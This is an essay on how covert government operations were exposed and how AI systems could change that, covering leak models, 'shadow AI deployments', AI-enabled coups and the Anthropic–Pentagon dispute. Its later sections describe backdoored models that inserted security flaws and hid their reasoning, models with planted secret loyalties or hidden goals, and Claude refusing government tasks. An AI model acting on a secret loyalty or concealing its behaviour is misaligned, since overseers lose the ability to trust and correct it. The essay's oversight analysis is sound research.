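Private resources left traces too, and investigators sometimes found them faster. The FBI traced the Watergate burglars' $100 bills to Barker's account in five days, and Walsh used Swiss bank records to reconstruct the Enterprise's profits. The bank, the CIA and the White House Communications Agency all kept records for their own purposes, outside the operators' control. In Cambodia, the operators did control the record, and it misled the Senate. An official record is therefore useful evidence only if somebody outside the operation made it or kept a copy.

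### Does conscience expose them?

Hal Knight is the one clear example of an insider who talked because he objected to what was done. He objected to the false Cambodia reports while in the Air Force and wrote to a senator after his career there ended. Most of the other insiders who talked had more immediate reasons. Dean was trying to reach a deal with prosecutors, and McCord was facing sentencing. Radford admitted copying papers for the Joint Chiefs during a polygraph test about a different leak. Hasenfus talked after Nicaraguan soldiers captured him. Mark Felt's motives for telling Time about the wiretaps are still disputed.

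*Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains the philosopher Charles Pigden's term "defectibility". A conspiracy is defectible if its members would lose little and gain a lot by revealing it. If such a conspiracy supposedly existed for years and nobody talked, that is a reason to doubt it existed.

What people stand to lose or gain by disclosing a secret can change over time. Knight had less to lose once he had left the Air Force, and Dean had more to gain once prosecutors were closing in. The idea that people weigh the two explains these cases better than a fixed level of honesty would. But it becomes circular if the disclosure is the only evidence that the person had more to gain, because it would then explain any disclosure. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* infers that Edward Snowden, who revealed the National Security Agency's surveillance in 2013, must have thought he had more to gain than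 to lose, apparently because he went ahead.

Officials' scruples had more effect inside the government than outside it. John McMahon insisted on a finding for the November 1985 missile flight, and Abraham Sofaer's threat to resign helped stop false testimony about it. Neither man told the public about the operation. An official with doubts is more likely to object to a colleague than to call a reporter, so an operation can continue even when people inside the government object to it.

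### Grimes's model of secrecy

The best-known attempt to quantify how the number of people involved affects secrecy is a model by David Robert Grimes, then a researcher at Oxford. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), he wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would involve too many people to stay secret.

The model uses the number of people who know the secret (N), the time in years (t), and the chance that any one of them leaks it in a given year, deliberately or by accident (p). If everyone has the same chance of leaking and acts independently, the probability that nobody leaks in a year is (1 − p)^N, and the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

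Grimes treats this as the average number of leaks per year, and assumes that leaks arrive at random at that rate and that a single one exposes the whole conspiracy. The probability of exposure by time t, which he calls L, is then:

L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

For a small group, this is very nearly N × p × t, so doubling the number of people or years roughly doubles the risk.

To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that had come out and assumed that each had reached at least a 50 per cent chance of exposure by the time it came out. The three were PRISM, the surveillance programme that Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis; and a scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI.

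| Case | People assumed | Years | Estimated leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He used the lowest rate, 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, to give conspirators the best chance of keeping their secret. Even so, if all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known of a faked landing, the model gives a 95 per cent chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

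### What critics found wrong with it

The headcounts are the weakest part of Grimes's estimate. For PRISM, Grimes counted the National Security Agency's whole staff. Robbins (2017) objected in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that the real number could have been hundreds or even tens. If only 300 people knew, the same method would give a leak rate a hundred times higher. Robbins also pointed out that none of the three examples was a group of 10 or 20 people. Most of the operations run from the White House were that size.

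Dentith objected in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* that the people who exposed these secrets were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, revealed misconduct at the FBI laboratory but had taken no part in it. Hagen thought Grimes could fairly reply that Whitehurst was still an FBI insider. But an institution's total staff is a poor guide to how many people might come across a secret, because that depends on how the institution divides its work.

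Hagen's more damaging objection is that leaks often change nothing. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that his company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress got involved, but little happened until Snowden produced documents. Beecher's 1969 newspaper story about Cambodia also had little effect.

Hagen goes too far in arguing that the Tuskegee study proves Grimes's analysis invalid. He is right that the secret lasted 40 years. Grimes counted only the 25 years after penicillin had made the lack of treatment plainly indefensible, but the doctors had deceived the men since 1932. Even so, at Grimes's own leak rate, 6,700 people would have about a one in three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years, so the fact that this one lasted that long doesn't refute the model.

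The original paper's graphs also mistakenly showed the cumulative chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, which is impossible because exposure is permanent. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the formula for groups that change in size. The error did not affect results for groups of constant size.

The corrected model is still flawed because it treats a probability as a rate. A yearly probability can't exceed one, so in the model no group, however large, can reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure in less than about three years. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied almost the same leak rate week by week to 886,640 drug-company employees, and the chance of exposure reached 95 per cent in 45 weeks. Calculating by the year would have given about three years. The result should not depend so much on the unit of time,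 though for a small group the unit makes almost no difference.

### Twenty-five people for two years

If 25 people keep a secret for two years, Grimes's preferred leak rate gives about a 0.02 per cent chance of exposure, or one in 4,900. His highest rate gives 1.2 per cent. At his preferred rate, the group would reach an even chance of exposure after about 6,800 years.

The contra supply operation was roughly this size and lasted about this long after the ban, but it was exposed because Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a plane, not because a member confessed. This does not refute Grimes's leak rate, since he deliberately left out discovery by outsiders, but it means that L measures only one of the ways a secret can come out. The main danger to the contra operation was probably flying old cargo planes over hostile soldiers, and that risk rose with the number of flights, just as the Watergate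 burglars' risk rose each time they entered the building.

Grimes cites Watergate, a small conspiracy that was exposed quickly, as a sign that true leak rates are higher than his estimate. But the burglary was discovered because Frank Wills, a security guard, noticed tape on a door. Insiders' testimony mattered later, in breaking the cover-up.

Twenty-five is also a low count for the contra operation, since foreign officials, donors, CIA officers and embassy staff knew parts of it. If 500 people knew enough to expose it, the risk of exposure over two years would be 0.4 per cent at Grimes's lowest rate and 21 per cent at the highest. That range is too wide to help anyone plan such an operation or catch one.

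The model can also overstate the danger a leak poses to a secret operation. Press reports described North's work for the contras in the summer of 1985, but official denials were enough to keep the operation going for more than a year, until the plane came down.

### How the Watergate conspiracy came apart

Grimes's model treats conspirators as identical and unconnected. Faulkner and Cheney's *The multiplexity of political conspiracy* (2013) studies the connections between the Watergate conspirators. (This Cheney is not the author of the Iran-Contra minority report.) The paper uses the historical record to chart five relations for each pair of conspirators: whether they worked together on illegal acts, quarrelled while the conspiracy was working, quarrelled once it was in crisis, passed money between them, or testified against each other.

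Masías, Valle and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Verdict Outcomes Using Social Network Measures*, reused the data on who worked with whom and described how Faulkner and Cheney had collected it. The data covers 61 people. A pair scored 1 if they had worked together on illegal espionage, money laundering or sabotage, and 0 otherwise. Faulkner and Cheney coded the relationships separately and agreed on all of them.

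Faulkner and Cheney compared the grids with the quadratic assignment procedure, which measures how closely two grids match, then repeatedly shuffles the names on one and measures again. If the real match is much closer than nearly all the shuffled ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance. Ordinary significance tests would be misleading here because one quarrelsome person affects many pairs at once.

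Faulkner and Cheney found that all five kinds of relationship were connected. The conspiracy collapsed as people who had been bound together by illegal work and money quarrelled and testified against each other. Dean, for example, had arranged payments with the men he later accused.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable. A witness can give useful testimony only about people he dealt with, and trial testimony is one of the main sources for who worked with whom. *Key aspects of covert networks data collection* (Diviák, 2019) reports that researchers consider data quality among the greatest challenges in studying covert networks. The match between the grids also doesn't show that quarrels caused the betrayals, because prosecutors may have pressed hardest on the people who had worked most closely together.

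In a related study, Faulkner and Cheney found that people who connected otherwise separate members of the network were more likely to be convicted. Masías and colleagues confirmed this with a machine-learning model that classified verdicts with 97 per cent accuracy. Only seven of the 61 people counted as guilty, so the researchers added 42 artificial guilty cases to train and test the model, which makes the accuracy figure less impressive.

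The seven, presumably the five burglars, Hunt and Liddy, were the first people convicted. Counting only them as guilty leaves out the senior aides whom a jury convicted later. That count is better evidence of whom investigators could reach first than of who was most responsible. Barker, whose bank account led the FBI to the campaign, is a good example.

### The operations nobody found

The failure rate, meaning the share of attempted operations that were exposed, is unknown because nobody knows how many officials attempted. As Hagen points out, nobody can give an example of a secret that is still being kept. The six operations in the table could be the only ones, in which case every operation failed to stay secret, or another 54 could still be hidden, in which case only one in ten did.

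Grimes acknowledged that using exposed cases might make his leak rate too high. He thought his generous headcounts more than offset this. They do lower the estimate, but he had no measure of how large either error was.

The missing cases also make it hard to say what causes exposure. All six operations relied on false or missing records, but this does not show that falsifying records fails, because operations that stayed hidden that way would not be in the table. Careless operators are probably overrepresented too. The Watergate planners sent the campaign's own head of security into the building, and a better-run burglary might never have been discovered.

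The six cases are also not independent. Four come from Nixon's presidency and two from Reagan's. *Watergate and Vietnam* (Griffin, 2012) traces much of what people call Watergate to the Vietnam War, so several of the Nixon cases may share a cause as well as staff.

*The dynamical structure of political corruption networks* (Ribeiro, Alves and colleagues, 2018) examined 27 years of Brazilian corruption scandals and found that the groups involved rarely had more than eight members and that some people linked several scandals. That resembles Hunt, Liddy and Barker's move from the Fielding break-in to Watergate. But the Brazilian scandals, like the American ones, had been exposed, and an investigator who catches someone for one crime may learn of his others, while an unconnected group stays hidden.

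The Fielding break-in came out this way. Dean told prosecutors about it because they were already pursuing him over Watergate. Without the Watergate burglary, police files might still list the Fielding break-in as the work of an addict. The Plumbers also came across Radford's spying by accident. These discoveries are good evidence that some operations had survived every direct check on them, but we can't tell from them how many others did.

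## What would change if the hidden apparatus were an AI system

All six operations depended on people to listen to calls, keep accounts, type letters or fly planes, and several of those people later became witnesses. AI systems can now do some of that work. Officials who used one in an off-the-books operation would need to trust fewer people, and might not need anyone in Hal Knight's position.

### What counts as a shadow AI deployment

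In a shadow AI deployment, officials organise the use of an AI system for government work that needs someone else's authority, and they keep it from the people who oversee that work. "Shadow AI" usually means something much more ordinary, such as an employee pasting a draft letter into a chatbot that her agency hasn't approved because it saves her an hour. She may leak personal data and get into trouble, but she is doing her own job with the wrong tool.

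The system might be missing from every budget and inventory. Or officials might use an approved system for unapproved work, much as Michael Furlong used an information contract to pay for spies. Overseers might even know about the system and its work but not know that someone had trained it to favour a particular official, which researchers call a secret loyalty. Like the Menu reports, the official description would then be accurate except on the most important point.

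A classified AI programme is not a shadow deployment if the right officials and committees know about it. Some cases will be hard to judge because nobody has set clear rules. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in June 2026 federal agencies wanted to use Mythos, a powerful model from the AI company Anthropic, but the White House had given them no guidance. An agency that went ahead would have lacked clear approval, but it is hard to say whose authority it would have bypassed.

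### Fewer people who can refuse or talk

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most ambitious argument that AI removes old checks, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, but a leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need their cooperation.

They also worry about exclusive access to the best systems. Rising costs may leave very few organisations able to build them. A few executives or officials inside one of those organisations could demand unrestricted use of the most powerful model, citing security. Once AI systems can do AI research, those few could also do without the human researchers who would otherwise know what the model can do.

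The paper is about coups, and it assumes AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons design and hacking, which Davidson and his co-authors say is far beyond the systems of 2025. An off-the-books operation needs much less capable AI, which might replace some of the bookkeepers and typists Oliver North needed. The paper's civil service scenario also involves no secrecy. A popular president announces that loyal AI systems will take over work across the executive branch, and goes ahead despite resignations. A leader who can do that openly has little reason to build a hidden apparatus.

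*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) is closer to the historical cases. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI systems to refuse orders less often than people do. The people who carry out a president's orders have several reasons to resist. The law protects them from punishment if they refuse to break it, a later administration might prosecute them if they obey an illegal order, and they have moral and political commitments. An AI system has none of these reasons by default, and its makers will probably optimise it for obedience unless the law requires something else. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect fewer leaks, because developers will build government systems to protect secrets. Officials may therefore give those systems their most controversial work.

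The argument about refusals fits the record well, since a system that did as it was told would not have objected as John McMahon and Abraham Sofaer did. The argument about leaks needs some adjustment, because few of the insiders who talked did so out of conscience. But AI would also remove the witnesses who talked to protect themselves, as John Dean did when he sought a deal, because prosecutors have nothing to offer an AI system in exchange for testimony.

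People who make this argument disagree about how soon it matters. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI systems that exist or are in development could create many of these risks, though they concede that AI has not yet transformed the executive branch. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) also relies on current technology. It uses the law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for an AI system that nobody can fully explain, used inside a programme that outsiders are not allowed to see. A committee that gained access to the programme might still not learn why the system had acted. In 1973, by contrast, senators understood the Cambodia records as soon as Knight explained them.

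*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies have good reason to test whether a model secretly favours its developer or a foreign government. They have much less reason to test whether it favours the officials they work for. The executive also has great influence over AI companies through contracts, export licences for chips, and antitrust enforcement, so a company might shape a model to please the administration without being asked.

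These are arguments about a possible future. Davidson and his co-authors invented their scenarios to illustrate the risk, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a research agenda, and FAI describes a motive for officials, not something they have done.

### Staffing the contra operation with AI

The contra supply operation had more than 20 full-time employees by the summer of 1986, not counting North's office and the people who managed the money. The table gives a rough estimate of which jobs AI systems could do now.

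| Work | Who did it | With AI systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talking points, letters to donors, price lists | North, Robert Dutton, the fundraisers | A system can draft them, but someone has to meet the donors |
| Company accounts | Willard Zucker's firm in Geneva | A system can probably keep the ledgers, but a person must open and control the accounts |
| Flight schedules, orders for spare parts | Richard Gadd, then Dutton | A system can probably plan them, but a manager must deal with crews and breakdowns |
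| Carrying documents, buying land, getting permission to use bases | Robert Owen, William Haskell, Felix Rodriguez | People |
| Flying, loading and repairing the planes | Hired crews and mechanics | People |

The evidence is best for drafting and summarising. According to FAI, government staff already use commercial models for background research, memos and first drafts of letters. A BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, describes defence officials using Anthropic's Claude to sort large amounts of intelligence and to help compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

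Goodwin and Salem (2026) go further in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* and say that Claude now automates entire processes. But their example, in which a system surveys a country, picks targets and carries out an operation, is explicitly theoretical. O'Keefe and colleagues describe an agent that can do any computer-based task as something AI companies aim to build. So it is uncertain whether a system could keep the books of several companies for two years without a person correcting it.

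Flying could in principle be automated. Rozenshtein mentions an AI-controlled F-16 that competed well against human pilots in mock dogfights. But that was a project of the Pentagon's research agency, while the Enterprise bought old cargo planes in poor condition and needed people to load them and drop the supplies.

AI would therefore have reduced the office staff but left the airfield operation much as it was. In Grimes's model, cutting the number of people involved from 25 to 20 would lower the risk of a leak by about a fifth. But the flights would still have needed crew members like Eugene Hasenfus, and Nicaraguan soldiers could still have shot down the planes with missiles.

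If an AI system had done the work of North's assistant, Robert Earl, investigators trying to learn who had given the orders would have had one fewer witness. Earl could testify about what North had told him of Casey's role. Without him, investigators would have needed the system's records.

AI could make a larger difference to operations that handle information than to those that move cargo. In the White House wiretaps, FBI agents listened to calls and wrote summaries, which AI systems do well. In the Cambodia bombing, a system that processed the coordinates could have produced both the true and the false versions without Knight, though the pilots and navigators would still have known where they were. Rozenshtein says that in Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing video and other intelligence, 20 people using AI can do what once took 2,000. The Social Security data dispute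 also concerns a small group with control of a cloud account.

### What an AI system still depends on

An AI system needs a model, computers to run it, access to data, and people to administer all three. Several companies may be involved. Goodwin and Salem point out that Claude also reaches agencies through products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon. Officials who replaced a few clerks with an AI system might come to depend on engineers who had never met them and had no particular loyalty to them.

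A system in regular use also produces many records. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, imagines a model that a president consults privately before major decisions. It would generate instructions, answers and logs, some of which he thinks would count as presidential records. He wrote this in January 2026, three months before the Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act void.

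DiNapoli also suggests that Congress could refuse to fund such a model unless it preserved its prompts, outputs and logs. A president's lawyers would find this much harder to dispute than his other suggestion because it rests on Congress's power of appropriation, but it would not cover a system that officials paid for with outside money. He notes that most current limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president.

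AI logs could be even more useful to investigators than North and Poindexter's recovered messages, since they might record the exact instruction an official gave. But they would help little if that official controlled the only copy.

An AI system may also refuse. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court cited occasions when Claude had reportedly refused tasks the government requested. Anthropic later resolved the problems. A refusal can therefore interrupt officials' work, but how long the interruption lasts depends partly on the supplier. The refusal also stays within the system unless someone has designed the system to report it. Knight, by contrast, did the work he objected to but later wrote to a senator.

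Operators can't always be sure what a system will do, either. In a 2024 experiment that FAI describes, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour failed and led the models to hide their reasoning. The researchers had planted the behaviour, so the experiment does not show that models develop it by themselves, but it does suggest that an official who thought his system was obedient could be wrong. Davidson and his co-authors make the same point about a coup leader whose AI systems only appear to be on his side.

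Mistakes could also expose an operation. An AI system might make fewer slips like the one that sent Brunei's gift to the wrong account, but it can make different mistakes, faster and on other people's computers. By October 2026 Anthropic had reported new AI misbehaviour, some of it on US government websites, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

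### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first developer of advanced AI to have its tools in government agencies doing classified work. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account of its dispute with the Defense Department. In that account, the department started using Claude in March 2025 under a special policy for government, and in September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

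Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on a court opinion. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept the department's terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

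According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon holds that it must be free to use any tool it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate how it operates. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave a practical version of this argument on CNBC in November. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the department's suppliers develop weapons, so a model they can't use for that is a supply chain risk. Michael also mentioned restrictions on battlefield management, so his list was wider than the two exceptions Anthropic describes.

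Anthropic says that the military should make operational decisions and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Amodei argued that current AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The company also said domestic mass surveillance would violate individual rights, as Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports.

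The courts have split over the designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She wrote that the department's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how the technology works. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered authorised.

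The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the cases involved different laws. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and held that the law before it did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's part. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

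Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

### The Pentagon kept using Claude

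Hegseth had announced a six-month phase-out, which ended in late August. The BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude at the end of September, for research, intelligence work and military operations against Iran. On 5 October the department told the BBC it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", and it gave MeriTalk the same statement for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he gave a narrower answer, saying it was not using Claude for "war activities", supply chain activities or the things Anthropic refused to do. He may have been speaking loosely.

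The delay probably had a technical cause. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that such tools are hard to remove once a department has built them into a larger system.

This was not a shadow AI deployment, because Hegseth had set the timetable himself and a government lawyer had said openly that the wind-down would last until 30 September. But the details of the late use came from former officials and contractors, some of whom were not authorised to speak to the press. AI had taken over some of the analysis, but plenty of people close to it could still talk to the press.

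### Whether a supplier is a check

Anthropic's refusal brought a dispute about military AI into public view. It led to two lawsuits, and in one of them the judge examined an internal Pentagon memorandum. Goodwin and Salem write that the company's resolve, not law or oversight, stopped the department from using Claude for autonomous weapons. Their worry about this is reasonable, because another company might have agreed.

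One supplier's refusal may only delay a customer who has alternatives, as Gadd had when Venezuela would not sell him planes. The Pentagon signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI while Anthropic's case was in the courts. By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, and other suppliers will have noticed that loss.

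The Pentagon also has a point about legitimacy. A software supplier that vetoed lawful operations would be using a power nobody gave it, and voters could not remove the head of the company as they can remove a president who misuses the military.

A shadow deployment poses a more basic problem, because the people hiding it would have no reason to ask the supplier for different terms. Anthropic could object because the Pentagon asked openly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government version of Claude after deployment. The court relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. A supplier that can't access a system after delivery can't sabotage a lawful operation, and it probably can't stop an unlawful one either.

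A supplier could still help with oversight without deciding what the military may do. It could keep its own record of which offices have its models and under what contract, and hand it over when a court or inspector asks. Bernard Barker's bank helped the FBI in the same way.

### Outside evaluators

FAI wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to test whether government models are loyal to the law or to particular officials. The GAO's 1972 report on Nixon's campaign accounts gives the idea some historical support.

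The evaluator would need more than permission to question the models. In another experiment that FAI describes, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. Only teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and its training data found it, while a team that could only ask the model questions failed.

Such tests would be better at detecting secret loyalties than hidden deployments, because an evaluator can test only the models it knows about. The GAO has also been slow on the Social Security data. If a model is already in use, a correct answer two years later might come too late to matter, as it did for the Menu bombing.

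### Several suppliers

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would not spread through every agency. They also recommend that developers share their best capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group would have much better AI than the people overseeing it.

But this safeguard conflicts with relying on suppliers to refuse, because any one refusal matters less when a department has more suppliers. *AI-Enabled Coups* lists technically enforced terms of service among the protections that a leader cannot remove alone. In this dispute the terms were contractual, and the Pentagon responded to them by changing suppliers.

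Applying the same legal limits to every supplier would remove most of the conflict. Goodwin and Salem suggest that Congress bar contractors from providing systems for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or make the Defense Department certify that it is not using AI for either purpose. Congress set a similar restriction in a 2019 defense law, which limited purchases from certain Chinese companies. Officials could still break such a rule in secret, but they couldn't avoid it by switching to a more willing company.

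### AI that follows the law

*AI-Enabled Coups* and O'Keefe et al. both consider building AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. Such systems would be the most direct replacement for the human refusals that AI would remove, but what they refused would depend on who decides what the law means. A law-following AI system might well have accepted the Intelligence Oversight Board's opinion on the Boland Amendment, as North did. O'Keefe et al. therefore ask whether Congress should reform the Office of Legal Counsel, so that it can't approve a harmful use of AI through a biased opinion.

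Davidson and his co-authors add that an AI system may not know enough about a task to judge whether it is legal. People can lack that knowledge too, as Barker and Martinez did when they relied on Howard Hunt's word.

An AI system would need much less legal judgement to follow a narrower rule against falsifying government records. It could recognise that two reports give different coordinates for the same bombs, or that a letter to Congress contradicts the files it was based on, without interpreting the Constitution. Officials could still write the false report themselves, but then at least one person would know what had happened and could later testify.

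### Reporting to Congress

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could send committees automatic updates, comply with subpoenas without an official's help, or alert Congress to possible abuses. A reporting system outside the Pentagon's control might have sent the Senate the true coordinates of the bombing in Cambodia in March 1973.

An AI system that reported too readily could expose legitimate secrets or send committees too many false alarms, and the executive would probably claim that Congress was intruding on the president's powers. The people running a hidden deployment would not choose a system that reported on them, so every model the government could buy would have to include the reporting function.

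Congress would then have to act on what it received, which it did not do after the first reports of the Menu bombing. Goodwin and Salem would rather rely on career civil servants for early warning, because civil servants can explain why something matters. That would keep the kind of witness that O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI to remove.

### Discovery by accident

None of these safeguards would replace Frank Wills, the Watergate guard, or the soldiers who shot down the C-123. A night guard would not catch an AI system that only reads files, but people may notice when someone acts on its results by arresting them, publishing their secrets or breaking into their computers.

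The victims may not know whom to blame. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an AI system that hacks a rival politician without revealing that it belongs to the government. In 1971, Lewis Fielding could similarly see the damage to his office but didn't know who was behind it.
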